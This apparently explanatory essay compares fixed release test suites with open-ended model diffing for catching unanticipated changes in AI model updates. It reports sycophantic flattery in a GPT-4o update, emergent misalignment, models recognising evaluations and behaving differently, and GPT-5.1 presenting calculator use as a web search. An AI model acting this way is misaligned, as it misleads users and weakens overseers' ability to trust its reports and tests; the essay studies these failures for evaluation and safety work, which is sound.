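# Targeted tests and open-ended discovery of unanticipated changes in AI model updates

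## Model updates, release tests and the search for unknown changes

A model update is a new version of an AI model that people already use. The models discussed here are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers usually make the new version by further training the old one or a close relative of it. Before release, they run it through a *targeted suite*, a fixed set of tests, each designed to measure one behaviour or ability chosen in advance. Typical items are mathematics problems, coding tasks and requests for dangerous help that the model should refuse.

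Training can also produce an *unanticipated change*, a difference between versions that no test tracked because nobody had thought of it or nobody had built the test. Some researchers therefore argue for another kind of check, *open-ended discovery*, which compares the two versions and lists their differences without anyone specifying which to look for. These methods are a form of *model diffing*, which means describing how two models differ by comparing their outputs or internal computations.

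### How developers make an update

A developer first builds a base model by training a network on a very large body of text. This stage, called pretraining, adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts text well. Pretraining takes most of the computing power. The base model continues text competently but makes a poor assistant, so the developer turns it into an assistant in a shorter stage called post-training. An update is mostly another round of post-training.

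OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two steps in updating a model. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects ideal responses written by people or existing models and adjusts the model's parameters to make similar responses more likely. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes the higher-rated responses more likely. Among other things, the signals measure whether an answer is correct, safe and consistent with the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it.

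The weighting of those signals matters as much as the list. In the simplest arrangement the total reward for a response is a weighted sum,

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots$$

where each $r$ is one signal's rating and each $w$ its weight. Suppose a developer adds a signal based on users' thumbs-up clicks, gives it a weight of 0.2, and scales the others down to make room. Nobody has touched the signal that penalises flattery, yet it now counts for a fifth less. OpenAI's early assessment was that something of this kind helped to tip its GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it withdrew within days, towards flattering its users.

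OpenAI tests many small adjustments to the training process separately, then combines them into one model. Each adjustment can look harmless on its own, and only the final round of evaluation covers the combination.

### Why a change aimed at one behaviour moves others

A conventional program has separate code for separate functions, so a programmer can rewrite the spelling checker without changing the printer code. A language model uses one set of parameters for everything, so training it to be warmer in conversation changes parameters that it also uses to write code and refuse dangerous requests.

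Emergent misalignment is a stark example of an unanticipated change. Researchers fine-tuned models on computer code with security holes, and the models then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Most of the effect went away when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code itself cannot be the whole cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that, in the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, fine-tuning on harmful data from four unrelated domains drew on the same small set of internal patterns, which were present before any fine-tuning. Blocking those patterns during fine-tuning cut the rate of broadly harmful answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model produced harmful answers at rates of up to 45.4%. On this account, narrow fine-tuning strengthens a general character that the model could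 already play. The result covers only one fairly small model, but the intervention worked in both directions, which is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation would be.

Emergent misalignment starts from bad data, but ordinary updates may also change traits they don't target. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) raised 24 traits, including cooperation, power-seeking and appetite for risk, one at a time in three models. They used four methods: an instruction, a few examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning on 50 examples, and reinforcement learning. A judge model (a language model that rates other models' outputs) scored the altered model on every trait. On average, the other traits moved about a quarter as far as the target did.

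Some of the changes are hard to predict. Fine-tuning towards cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations and punitiveness by 0.62, on average across the three models. Hunter and colleagues also observed a shift that appears whichever trait they train, which they call drift. In one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, this shift was back towards the base model, as if part of the original post-training were being undone.

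This evidence suggests that developers can only partly forecast such side effects and write tests for them. When Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the effects of supervised fine-tuning from descriptions of the traits, its forecasts had a rank correlation of about 0.35 with the measured shifts (1 would be a perfect ordering, 0 no relation). Results from the same fine-tuning on the other models predicted the shifts much better, at 0.71, but getting them requires running the experiment. The team ran each combination only once, and an update with many reward signals may behave differently from fine-tuning on 50 examples. Still, the case for open-ended discovery depends on side effects being common and hard to list beforehand, and the study supports both.

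### What is inside the model: one example

Some discovery methods compare only what two models write. Others examine what happens inside the models, and describing them requires terms that a request for the lyrics of "Bohemian Rhapsody" can illustrate. *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a research post from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reports that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B often refuses requests for copyrighted text, whereas a DeepSeek model readily attempts them. These are two separate models, but the same terms apply to two versions of one model.

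The model handles the request as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and it writes its answer one token at a time. For each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. That score is a *logit*, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{\ell_v}}{\sum_u e^{\ell_u}}$$

Here $\ell_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. As an invented example, suppose "Sorry" has a logit of 6, "Sure" has a logit of 4, and all other tokens are negligible. The model then opens with "Sorry" about 88% of the time. If an update lowers the logit of "Sorry" to 4.5, this falls to about 62%. A tester who asks each version once will probably get two refusals and miss the change. The comparison method in *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) relies on this kind of difference between what the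 logits contain and what a few sampled answers show.

Before the model produces logits, it passes the request through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called an *activation*, for each token. At the last token of the lyrics request, a middle layer's activation presumably encodes that the subject is a song and that somebody owns the words, but no single number in the list stands for "song" or "copyright".

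A *feature* is a direction in the space of activations, a particular pattern across the whole list of numbers that tends to correspond to a recognisable concept or behaviour. If the activation contains a lot of the pattern, the feature is strongly active. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026), the technical paper behind Anthropic's post, bases its method on the hypothesis that networks represent concepts as such directions. However, a model seems to represent more concepts than its activations have numbers, so the directions overlap and nobody can read them off one by one.

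The usual remedy is to learn a *dictionary*, a large set of features of which few are active at once, and to rewrite each activation as a combination of those few. A *sparse autoencoder* learns one for a single model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a paper on Claude 3 Sonnet that first came out in 2024, lays out the procedure, which has two layers. The first, the encoder, takes in an activation and computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary. The second, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results, to get back as close as possible to the original:

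$$x \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_F d_F$$

The activation is $x$, the constant $b$ is an offset, each $d$ is a feature's direction and each $f$ is that feature's strength. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total strength of the active features. With only the first penalty, the autoencoder could spread every activation over thousands of features and reconstruct it very well without making anything clearer. The second penalty forces it to use only a few. For example, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a crosscoder, a variant trained on two models at once, with 131,072 features and a limit of about 200 active at a time.

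For the lyrics request, the rewritten activation might be 4 units of "refuse on copyright grounds", 3 of "song lyrics", 1 of "polite request", and zero of nearly everything else. The autoencoder supplies only numbered directions. A person or a language model then labels a feature by looking through the texts on which it is most active and describing what they have in common, and the label can be wrong.

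Researchers can test a label by *steering*, which means adding or removing the feature's direction while the model runs and checking whether the behaviour changes. In the example, that means setting the 4 to zero or to a much larger number. When Jiralerspong and Bricken suppressed the copyright feature, GPT-OSS-20B stopped refusing and tried to write out the song, though its output soon turned into invented text. When they amplified the feature, the model refused to share a peanut butter and jelly sandwich recipe on the grounds that it was copyrighted.

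### Two ways to examine a new version

| | Targeted suite | Open-ended discovery |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | One version at a time, with questions on a chosen behaviour and a rule for scoring the answers | Both versions, with a broad sample of prompts or text that nobody picked for a particular behaviour |
| What comes out | A score for each chosen behaviour, which the developer compares with the old version's score | A list of candidate differences, whose importance is not yet known |
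| In the lyrics example | The share of 200 requests for song lyrics that the model refuses | An entry such as "the new version cites copyright more often", somewhere among many others |
| What escapes it | Any behaviour that has no test | Any difference that the sample does not bring out |

The argument for adding discovery is that fixed evaluations "can only detect what they were designed to measure", as Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) write in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. Their method runs two models on the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations and produces statements of the form "Model A does X more". Comparing two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite this way showed that the newer one used tables more often, which nobody had documented. The change is fairly harmless, but it is the kind that people don't write tests for.

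"Without a prior question" slightly overstates how open-ended discovery is, because somebody still picks the prompts, and with internal methods also the layer and the dictionary size. Each of these choices affects which differences can appear. Developers already do some open-ended search by hand before launch, when experienced staff chat with a candidate model and report anything odd. With a test suite, unlike a list of differences, a developer can decide in advance what score would stop a release.

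### Where model diffing comes from

Model diffing takes its name from *diff*, a program that Douglas McIlroy wrote at Bell Labs in the early 1970s for the Unix operating system. It compares two files and prints the lines that differ, so that a reviewer can read fifty changed lines instead of a million. Comparing the parameters of two versions of a network in this way would yield billions of slightly different numbers with no individual meaning. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) credits the idea of diffing models for safety review to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018, and introduced a comparison of dictionary features instead of parameters. The team trained a dictionary of one million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model together, and found between four and five thousand features specific to each. *Stage-Wise Model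 Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, soon added a method that fine-tunes one dictionary alongside the model and tracks which features change. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used model diffing in its 2025 release report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to follow how signs that the model recognised tests emerged during training.

### The dispute

Researchers disagree about whether a developer with a good targeted suite should also compare each new version with the old one without a specific question in mind, and act on the result. One objection is that the results are noisy, because a model can answer the same question differently on a second try. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an early study in which a single version disagreed with itself at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. Another objection is that the results are hard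 to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that features exclusive to one model tend to be active very often and to mix several meanings. A third objection is that discovery takes too long for a release schedule. Kocher and colleagues point to exercises in which some teams failed to uncover a model's hidden biases after tens of researcher-hours.

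## What a fixed set of release tests can and cannot detect

Those three objections concern the remedy. Whether a developer needs one depends on how much a good targeted suite already catches, and how a single test works determines much of that.

### One test taken apart

A regression test is a check that a developer repeats on every new version of a model to see whether anything has got worse. A regression test for *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, needs prompts, a scorer, a comparison and a launch threshold.

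The prompts create situations in which the model might flatter the user. In one, a user describes a weak business plan and asks whether to quit a steady job for it. The scorer gives each answer a number, here 1 if it is sycophantic and 0 if it is frank. A short program can score arithmetic, but a judge model following written instructions usually scores sycophancy. To compare the two versions, the developer runs both on the same prompts and subtracts the old version's share of sycophantic answers from the new version's. The launch threshold, set in advance, is the difference that would stop the release, such as a rise of more than two percentage points.

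Models choose their words partly at random, so a test that asks each prompt only once can misjudge how a model usually responds. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured this for refusals in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. It collected 20 answers to each prompt under different random seeds and temperatures (temperature controls how random the word choice is) and treated the majority verdict as correct. A single answer agreed with that majority 92.5% of the time, so a tester who asks once would misjudge about one prompt in 13. Three answers per prompt raised agreement to 95%.

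A harm rate also depends on the judge that scores the answers, as Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A stricter judge that counts borderline answers as harmful produces a higher rate for the same model. A developer who improves the judge between releases therefore has to run the old model again with the new judge. Otherwise, the difference between the scores combines the effects of changing the model and changing the judge.

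### How many prompts a test needs

If the old version gives a sycophantic answer 2% of the time and the new version 4%, a test of 200 prompts would yield about 4 sycophantic answers from the old version and 8 from the new one. Chance alone would often produce a difference that large between two identical versions.

A power calculation finds the number of prompts that makes luck an unlikely explanation. The developer first picks two error rates. A 5% significance level means accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when the versions do not differ. A power of 80% means an 80% chance of noticing the change when it is real. With $p_1$ and $p_2$ as the two rates, the number of prompts per version is approximately

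$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for 5% significance (counting changes in either direction) and 80% power. Their sum squared is about 7.85. The bracket is 0.0196 + 0.0384 = 0.058, and the denominator is 0.02 squared, or 0.0004, so the test needs about 1,140 prompts per version. With 200 per version, the chance of detecting the doubling drops to roughly one in five.

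The same formula gives very different answers for other changes:

| Rate in the old version | Rate in the new version | Prompts needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | about 100 |
| 2% | 4% | about 1,140 |
| 0.5% | 1% | about 4,670 |
| 0.02% | 0.04% | about 118,000 |

The last three rows all describe a doubling in a behaviour's rate. The number of prompts needed to detect the doubling grows roughly in proportion to the behaviour's rarity.

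The formula treats every prompt as a separate draw. A developer who runs 100 prompts 12 times each collects 1,200 answers but still tests only 100 situations. Running both versions on the same prompts can often reduce the number of prompts needed, because this paired comparison removes the variation that comes from some prompts being harder than others.

Detecting a small loss in a common ability also takes many test tasks. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes such a loss from April 2026. The company had added an instruction to the system prompt (the standing text a developer places before the user's message) of Claude Code, its programming tool, limiting the model to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final reply. Several weeks of internal evaluations had shown no regression. While investigating complaints about quality, engineers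 removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April, four days after shipping it. Although this was a change to the product around the model, the same statistics apply to model updates. If the drop was from 70% of tasks solved to 67% (the starting figure is invented), detecting it reliably would take about 3,800 tasks per version.

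Kaur calculates how much evidence a test suite provides when it finds no failures. If 520 prompts produce no failures, the odds that the true harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1% rise by a factor of about 14. The odds that it is 0.05% rather than 0.1% rise by a factor of only 1.3. A suite of ordinary size therefore gives good evidence about common harms and very little about rare ones. Kaur works at the research lab of a company that sells security testing, but the arithmetic is simple to check.

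All of this assumes that the prompts can bring the behaviour out. Suppose the new version has started urging angry users to act on impulse, and no prompt in the suite comes from an angry user. Both versions then score zero, $p_2 - p_1$ is zero, and the formula has no answer at any sample size. Kaur's framework leads to the same conclusion. Let $q_1$ be the chance that one trial elicits the harm from a bad model, and $q_0$ the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. The evidence from $n$ clean trials, measured in bits, is

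$$n \times \left|\log_2 \frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right|$$

If none of the prompts elicit the behaviour, $q_1$ and $q_0$ are equal and the logarithm is zero, so even a million clean trials provide no evidence.

### The blind-spot argument

The case against relying on suites alone generalises this last point. It appears in nearly the same form in Kempf and colleagues (February 2026), in Jiralerspong and Bricken, and in Anthropic's post of March 2026. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

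1. A suite's scores change only if the model's answers to the suite's own prompts change in a way that its scorers count.
2. People write prompts and a scorer for a behaviour only after they have thought of the behaviour and found a way to measure it.
3. An update can change behaviours that nobody has thought of or found a way to measure.
4. Therefore an update can change how a model behaves while every score stays where it was.

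Premise 1 is true by construction. Premise 2 is Anthropic's main claim, that human-written benchmarks "can only test for risks we have already conceptualized and learned to measure". Premise 3 is empirical, and the spillovers between traits that Hunter and colleagues measured are evidence for it.

A change nobody thought of can still affect the score on a test written for another reason, so Anthropic's stronger claim that suites are by definition incapable of discovering unknown unknowns goes a little too far. Kempf and colleagues fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice, and its answers also shrank from an average of 496 tokens to 68. Few developers would test answer length, but a change that large would probably lower several ordinary scores. The developer would then know that something had changed, but not what. Similarly, in the Claude Code episode, engineers were measuring coding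 ability, and the score led them to a side effect of an instruction about length.

Passing every test in a fixed suite gives no assurance about behaviours the suite does not cover. This limitation does not establish how often untested behaviours change or how much harm those changes do, so it cannot by itself justify spending money to look for them. Justifying that spending requires evidence from actual cases.

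### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The usual example is OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, which Jiralerspong and Bricken name as a change that model diffing could hypothetically have flagged. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished it the next day. It had expected a fairly subtle change and did not announce it proactively. Staff monitored usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear to them that the model was not behaving as intended. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Late that night OpenAI edited the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday 28 April it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter statement.

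The fuller account, from 2 May, explains what the review had involved. The safety evaluations were the part that could formally block a launch.

| Stage of review | What OpenAI looked at | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results, including on behaviour |
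| Expert testing | Experienced staff talking at length with the candidate | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about tone and style; nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No problem that OpenAI reports |
| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small group of users who received the candidate | The users seemed to like it |

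The A/B test missed the problem, and the fault probably improved the update's results. OpenAI judged the test partly by the same kind of user feedback that it had added to the training rewards, and it acknowledges that this feedback can favour agreeable answers. A model that had learned to please users would therefore do well on the test.

Only the expert testers noticed a possible problem, and they had no metric to support their concerns. OpenAI had to choose between positive metrics and what it calls the testers' subjective flags. It launched the update and later called that the wrong decision.

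This history fits the blind-spot argument less well than its proponents suggest, because OpenAI already knew that sycophancy was a risk. Its written rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, explicitly discouraged it. Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and researchers at the company were already working on related problems such as emotional reliance on the model. But the deployment process included no test for sycophancy. On 2 May, four days after starting the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding one, which suggests that no technical obstacle had prevented it from doing so earlier.

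Sample size was not an obstacle either. Users noticed the change within a weekend, so it must have been large. If sycophantic answers had risen from 10% to 25% on suitable prompts (both figures are invented), about 100 prompts per version would have been enough to detect the increase. The business-plan regression test described above might well have caught the change.

### Three grades of anticipation

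The phrase "conceptualized and learned to measure" combines two conditions that can fail separately, and OpenAI's account adds another way for a change to get past the tests. It helps to rank unwelcome changes by how fully the developer had anticipated them.

Release tests can miss a behaviour because nobody thought of it. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the best-documented example. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began habitually mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. No evaluation score dropped. After the launch in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

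ChatGPT's mentions of goblins did not look alarmingly frequent at first, but the habit returned more strongly with GPT-5.4. OpenAI then found that it clustered among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, a reward signal designed to encourage this personality tended to score answers containing creature words above other answers to the same problem. The reward applied only in the Nerdy setting, but the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate outside it. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it picked up the habit too.

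Goblins are harmless, but the mechanism resembles the one behind the GPT-4o failure. In both cases, a reward signal with a reasonable purpose also rewarded something nobody intended, and the same process could produce harmful results.

**Conceived but not measured.** Sycophancy in GPT-4o belongs here. The developer knew about the risk and had no release test for it.

In spring 2025 OpenAI was testing its models for hallucination (stating invented things as fact) and deception, but it used the results more to track progress than to block releases. A model could therefore have shipped even if its scores had got worse. OpenAI has since promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a proxy measurement or a qualitative judgement.

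The boundaries between these grades are not sharp. Anthropic was already measuring coding quality when it shipped its word limits, but its first set of evaluations was too narrow to detect the drop. A behaviour can also move between grades. After the count in November 2025, OpenAI could no longer call the goblin habit unconceived, but two more models were released with it.

Open-ended discovery is most useful for changes that nobody thought of, because the existing tests would not reveal them however carefully they were run. If developers have thought of a behaviour but don't measure it, an open-ended comparison might substitute for the missing test. Writing the test is usually better, since it needs fewer answers and produces a number that the developer can compare with a threshold. Discovery could still have helped with GPT-4o, where the testers had a vague sense that something was off.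 A list of differences might have identified the problem and shown how often it occurred.

When a developer has measured a behaviour and released the model anyway, discovery adds nothing, because the developer lacked a rule for acting on the measurement. The lack of such a rule can also make discovery ineffective in the other grades. In April 2025, OpenAI had a warning from an open-ended check but gave more weight to its metrics. Anthropic notes that a single diff can surface thousands of features, only a small fraction of which may reflect real behavioural risks. A process that discounted a vague warning from experienced staff would probably have discounted an entry in that list too.

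Open-ended discovery can also miss changes. Kempf and colleagues took a model that other researchers had trained to assume that its user was a woman, and compared it with the original on 1,000 real conversations. Neither of their methods found the assumption, because those prompts hardly ever brought it out. The goblins would have been similarly hard to find. If the word had appeared in 2 of every 10,000 answers before GPT-5.1 (an invented rate), a 175% rise would raise it to 5.5 in 10,000, and detecting that change would require about 48,000 answers per version by the formula above. A comparison on 1,000 prompts would most likely have contained no goblins. By OpenAI's figures, mentions were nearly 80 times as common per response in the Nerdy setting as elsewhere, so a much smaller sample would have been enough if somebody had thought to include that setting.

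### What can be said for suites

One reply is that test suites improve over time, because each miss becomes a test and the next version cannot fail in the same way unnoticed. OpenAI added tests for sycophancy after the rollback, and Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Over several years, this produces a suite that covers most past faults, which is very useful because old faults do come back. When OpenAI began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, its programming tool, employees noticed the goblins immediately and added an instruction to suppress them.

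The weakness of adding a test after each problem is found is that users encounter the problem first. OpenAI accepts this to some extent, writing that real-world use helps it to spot subtle changes in tone or style. That seems acceptable for a quirk like mentioning goblins, but a few days is a lot of exposure when hundreds of millions of people are using a model that encourages distressed people to act on impulse. A growing suite also takes more work to maintain, and it raises more false alarms unless the developer corrects for the number of tests.

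Defenders of current practice can also point out that pre-release review already includes open-ended work. Besides expert testing, it includes red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave and adjust their approach to what they see. A skilled red-teaming attempt can provide far more evidence than a benchmark prompt. Kaur illustrates this with invented rates. Suppose a campaign would elicit harmful behavior from a bad model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. A single campaign that elicits none is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 passed prompts from a benchmark on which a bad model fails once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one half as often.

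Red teamers normally look for harms. Someone trying to extract instructions for a weapon has no particular reason to notice that the model has become too agreeable. OpenAI also says it reserves red teaming for frontier models and risky new products, so an update it expects to be subtle may not be red-teamed. Expert testing isn't restricted to such releases, but a few dozen people can hold only a limited number of conversations.

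The strongest reply is a newer method that scales up open-ended discovery and adds its findings to the test suite. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduces the method, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives the details. The developer takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, stripped of identifying information, and cuts each one off after a user's message. The candidate model then writes the next reply. An automated auditor searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the developer's list. The developer adds any new kind worth tracking to the list and sets a fixed grading prompt for it. The graders then estimate how often each behaviour will occur after release. After release, the developer runs the same graders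 on real traffic to check the estimates.

Simulating conversations with prompts from ordinary use addresses several weaknesses of fixed suites. Nobody has to imagine the situations in advance, and models have trouble recognising the simulation as a test. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it, in which case even a well-aimed test with enough prompts gives the wrong result. GPT-5.2 labelled nearly 100% of traditional evaluations as evaluations, but only 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones.

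Williams and colleagues also evaluated OpenAI's existing suite of "challenging prompts", which are real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. In 13 cases, the real rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The challenging prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change in 7 of these cases, about what chance would give, while the simulation did so in 12. The sample is small, and OpenAI ran the study on its own models with its own graders, but the gap is wide. Prompts chosen because an old model failed on them may be a poor guide to how a new model behaves in ordinary conversations.

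The automated audit, run on simulated conversations, would have found one unanticipated change before release. GPT-5.1 had a habit of using its web browser as a calculator and presenting this to the user as a search, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. It was the only new kind of misalignment that OpenAI identified in the ChatGPT traffic it studied, about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. The audit result is retrospective and concerns a single behaviour, the most frequent one in the study. The simulation also underestimated the behaviour in GPT-5.4, predicting it in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies when the real rate was 35.2.

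The limits on detecting rare behaviour have shifted but remain. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues describe coverage as now partly a sample-size problem, which more computing power can reduce, and partly an auditing problem that more computing power does not reduce. The auditor has to recognise a new behaviour as worth reporting, and in this study it looked only for misalignment, so it might have passed a model whose only fault was talking about goblins too much.

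## Comparing the outputs of two versions without choosing a question first

The auditor in OpenAI's simulation searches one model's replies for misbehaviour, so somebody still has to define misbehaviour. Comparing two versions' answers to the same prompts removes that requirement. The old version's answers are the baseline, and anything the new version does noticeably more or less often is a candidate finding, whether or not anyone would call it a fault.

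The simplest methods of this kind use only the text that the models write. They therefore work on closed models, which outsiders can use only through an API (an interface that accepts prompts and returns answers). They don't require training a dictionary on the two models, and their findings are already descriptions of behaviour. Anyone who proposes comparing activations or features therefore has to show that this finds something the simpler methods miss.

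### From paired answers to a list of hypotheses

Kempf and colleagues built such a pipeline by adapting VibeCheck, an earlier tool for describing how models differ in style. The prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. Each version answers each of 1,000 prompts once, in at most 1,024 tokens. The pipeline then takes four steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash receives a prompt with both answers and lists the ways in which they differ. Each entry names a property and the version that shows it more, for example "Model A is more verbose".
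2. The pipeline replaces "Model A" and "Model B" with a neutral placeholder and turns each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. An algorithm then groups neighbouring entries into clusters.
3. Gemini reads the entries in each cluster and writes a single hypothesis that somebody could check on new answers, such as "Provides short and concise answers".
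4. The pipeline restores the names and counts how many entries in the cluster pointed to each version. The majority sets the direction of the hypothesis. If the majority is below 65%, the pipeline discards the cluster.

The placeholder in step 2 helps prevent contradictory hypotheses. Suppose the two versions write answers of the same average length, but on any given prompt one answer happens to be longer. Without the placeholder, "A is more verbose" and "B is more verbose" could form separate clusters and each become a hypothesis. With it, the entries fall into one cluster, split roughly evenly between A and B, and the 65% rule removes them.

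A judge model then checks each hypothesis against individual pairs of answers. It receives the two answers in random order, is not told which version the hypothesis favours, and chooses one answer or neither. The pipeline drops any hypothesis that fails this check on the prompts that produced it, and tests the rest on 500 new prompts.

### Reading the answers through one dictionary

Step 1 depends on what a language model happens to detect. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) replaces this step with a fixed set of tens of thousands of features. A third model, the reader, processes every answer from both versions, and a sparse autoencoder trained on the reader records which features are active. Although the method uses a dictionary of features, it needs only the text from the two models being compared, not access to their internals.

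The reader model is Llama 3.3 70B, and its dictionary has 65,536 features. A feature counts as present in an answer if it is active on at least one token. For each feature, the method computes the share of each version's answers that contain it and subtracts one share from the other. It keeps up to 200 features with the largest differences, ignoring differences below three percentage points. Gemini relabels each of these features using ten passages that activate it and ten that do not, then condenses the labels into at most ten hypotheses for a judge model to check.

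Jiang and colleagues tested whether this method recovers a known difference. They had GPT-4o rewrite 500 chatbot answers in 13 different tones and compared the rewrites with the originals. A grader gave each of the top five features 1 point if it matched the true tone, half a point if it was related, and nothing otherwise. The average score was 0.8. A similar test on film descriptions, with genre as the known difference, gave 0.75.

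They also compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, on 1,000 general chat prompts. Each generation weighed trade-offs in more of its answers, and from GPT-4.1 onwards the models began to make personalised offers of further help. A search for prompt and answer features that increasingly occurred together suggested that newer models were more likely to treat objects as people when a user asked for role-play. The team generated 185 role-play prompts to check this, and GPT-5 treated objects as people almost every time, a behaviour that a targeted suite would be unlikely to test for.

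Generating hypotheses with language models alone cost two to eight times as much. The saving is greatest when there are many models to compare, because the reader processes each answer once and the results can be reused for any pair, whereas the language-model pipeline starts again for each comparison.

However, the checklist's features depend on the text used to train the dictionary, and a behaviour with no corresponding feature may go unrecorded. Jiang and colleagues found labels for only 61,521 of the 65,536 features. They suggest that this may be because Goodfire, which published the dictionary, removed many of the features for harmful content. If so, the checklist is poorly suited to safety review, where harmful content is much of what a reviewer hopes to catch.

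### How the two methods compare

Jiang and colleagues reported that their dictionary found larger differences than the language-model pipelines they built for comparison. Kempf and colleagues doubted the measure behind that result, which subtracts how often a behaviour appears in one model's answers from how often it appears in the other's. This conflates how common a behaviour is with how reliably it tells the two apart.

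They separate the two. For a hypothesis $h$ and a held-out pair of answers $t_i$, the judge's verdict $J(h,t_i)$ is 1 if the behaviour is stronger in the version that the hypothesis names, −1 if it is stronger in the other version, and 0 if the judge chooses neither. Over $n$ pairs,

$$f(h) = \frac{|\{i : J(h,t_i) \neq 0\}|}{n}, \qquad \text{acc}(h) = \frac{|\{i : J(h,t_i) = 1\}|}{|\{i : J(h,t_i) \neq 0\}|}$$

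Here $f$ is the *frequency* of the hypothesis and acc is its *accuracy*. An accuracy of 50% is no better than chance. For example, the hypothesis that a newer Gemini model uses more tables had a frequency of 11.4% and an accuracy of 96.5% on 500 pairs. This means the judge saw a difference in tables in 57 pairs, 55 of them in the expected direction.

The older kind of score is roughly $f \times (2\,\text{acc} - 1)$, where $f$ is the fraction of pairs in which a behaviour appears and $\text{acc}$ is how often it points to the right version when it does appear. A behaviour that appears in 10% of pairs and always points to the right version scores 0.1, and so does one that appears in every pair and points to the right version 55% of the time. The first could be a serious new fault in a particular situation, while the second is close to noise.

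Kempf and colleagues ran an improved language-model pipeline and a modified version of the dictionary method on three pairs of models. They changed the dictionary method to give the reader the prompt as well as the answer, because the meaning of "Yes, you should do it" depends on whether the question was "Should I help my friend?" or "Should I hurt my friend?". Two of the pairs contained a *test organism*, a model deliberately trained to have a known trait so that researchers can score a discovery method. The third pair was a real update. The table lists some of the hypotheses in shortened form, each with an abstraction score from 1 (particular words or punctuation) to 5 (broad tendencies), averaged over three language models.

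| Models compared | Method | Hypothesis about the changed or newer model | Frequency | Accuracy | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, before and after training on risky financial advice | Language model | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% | 5.0 |
| | Language model | Gives much shorter answers | 82.6% | 94.2% | 4.0 |
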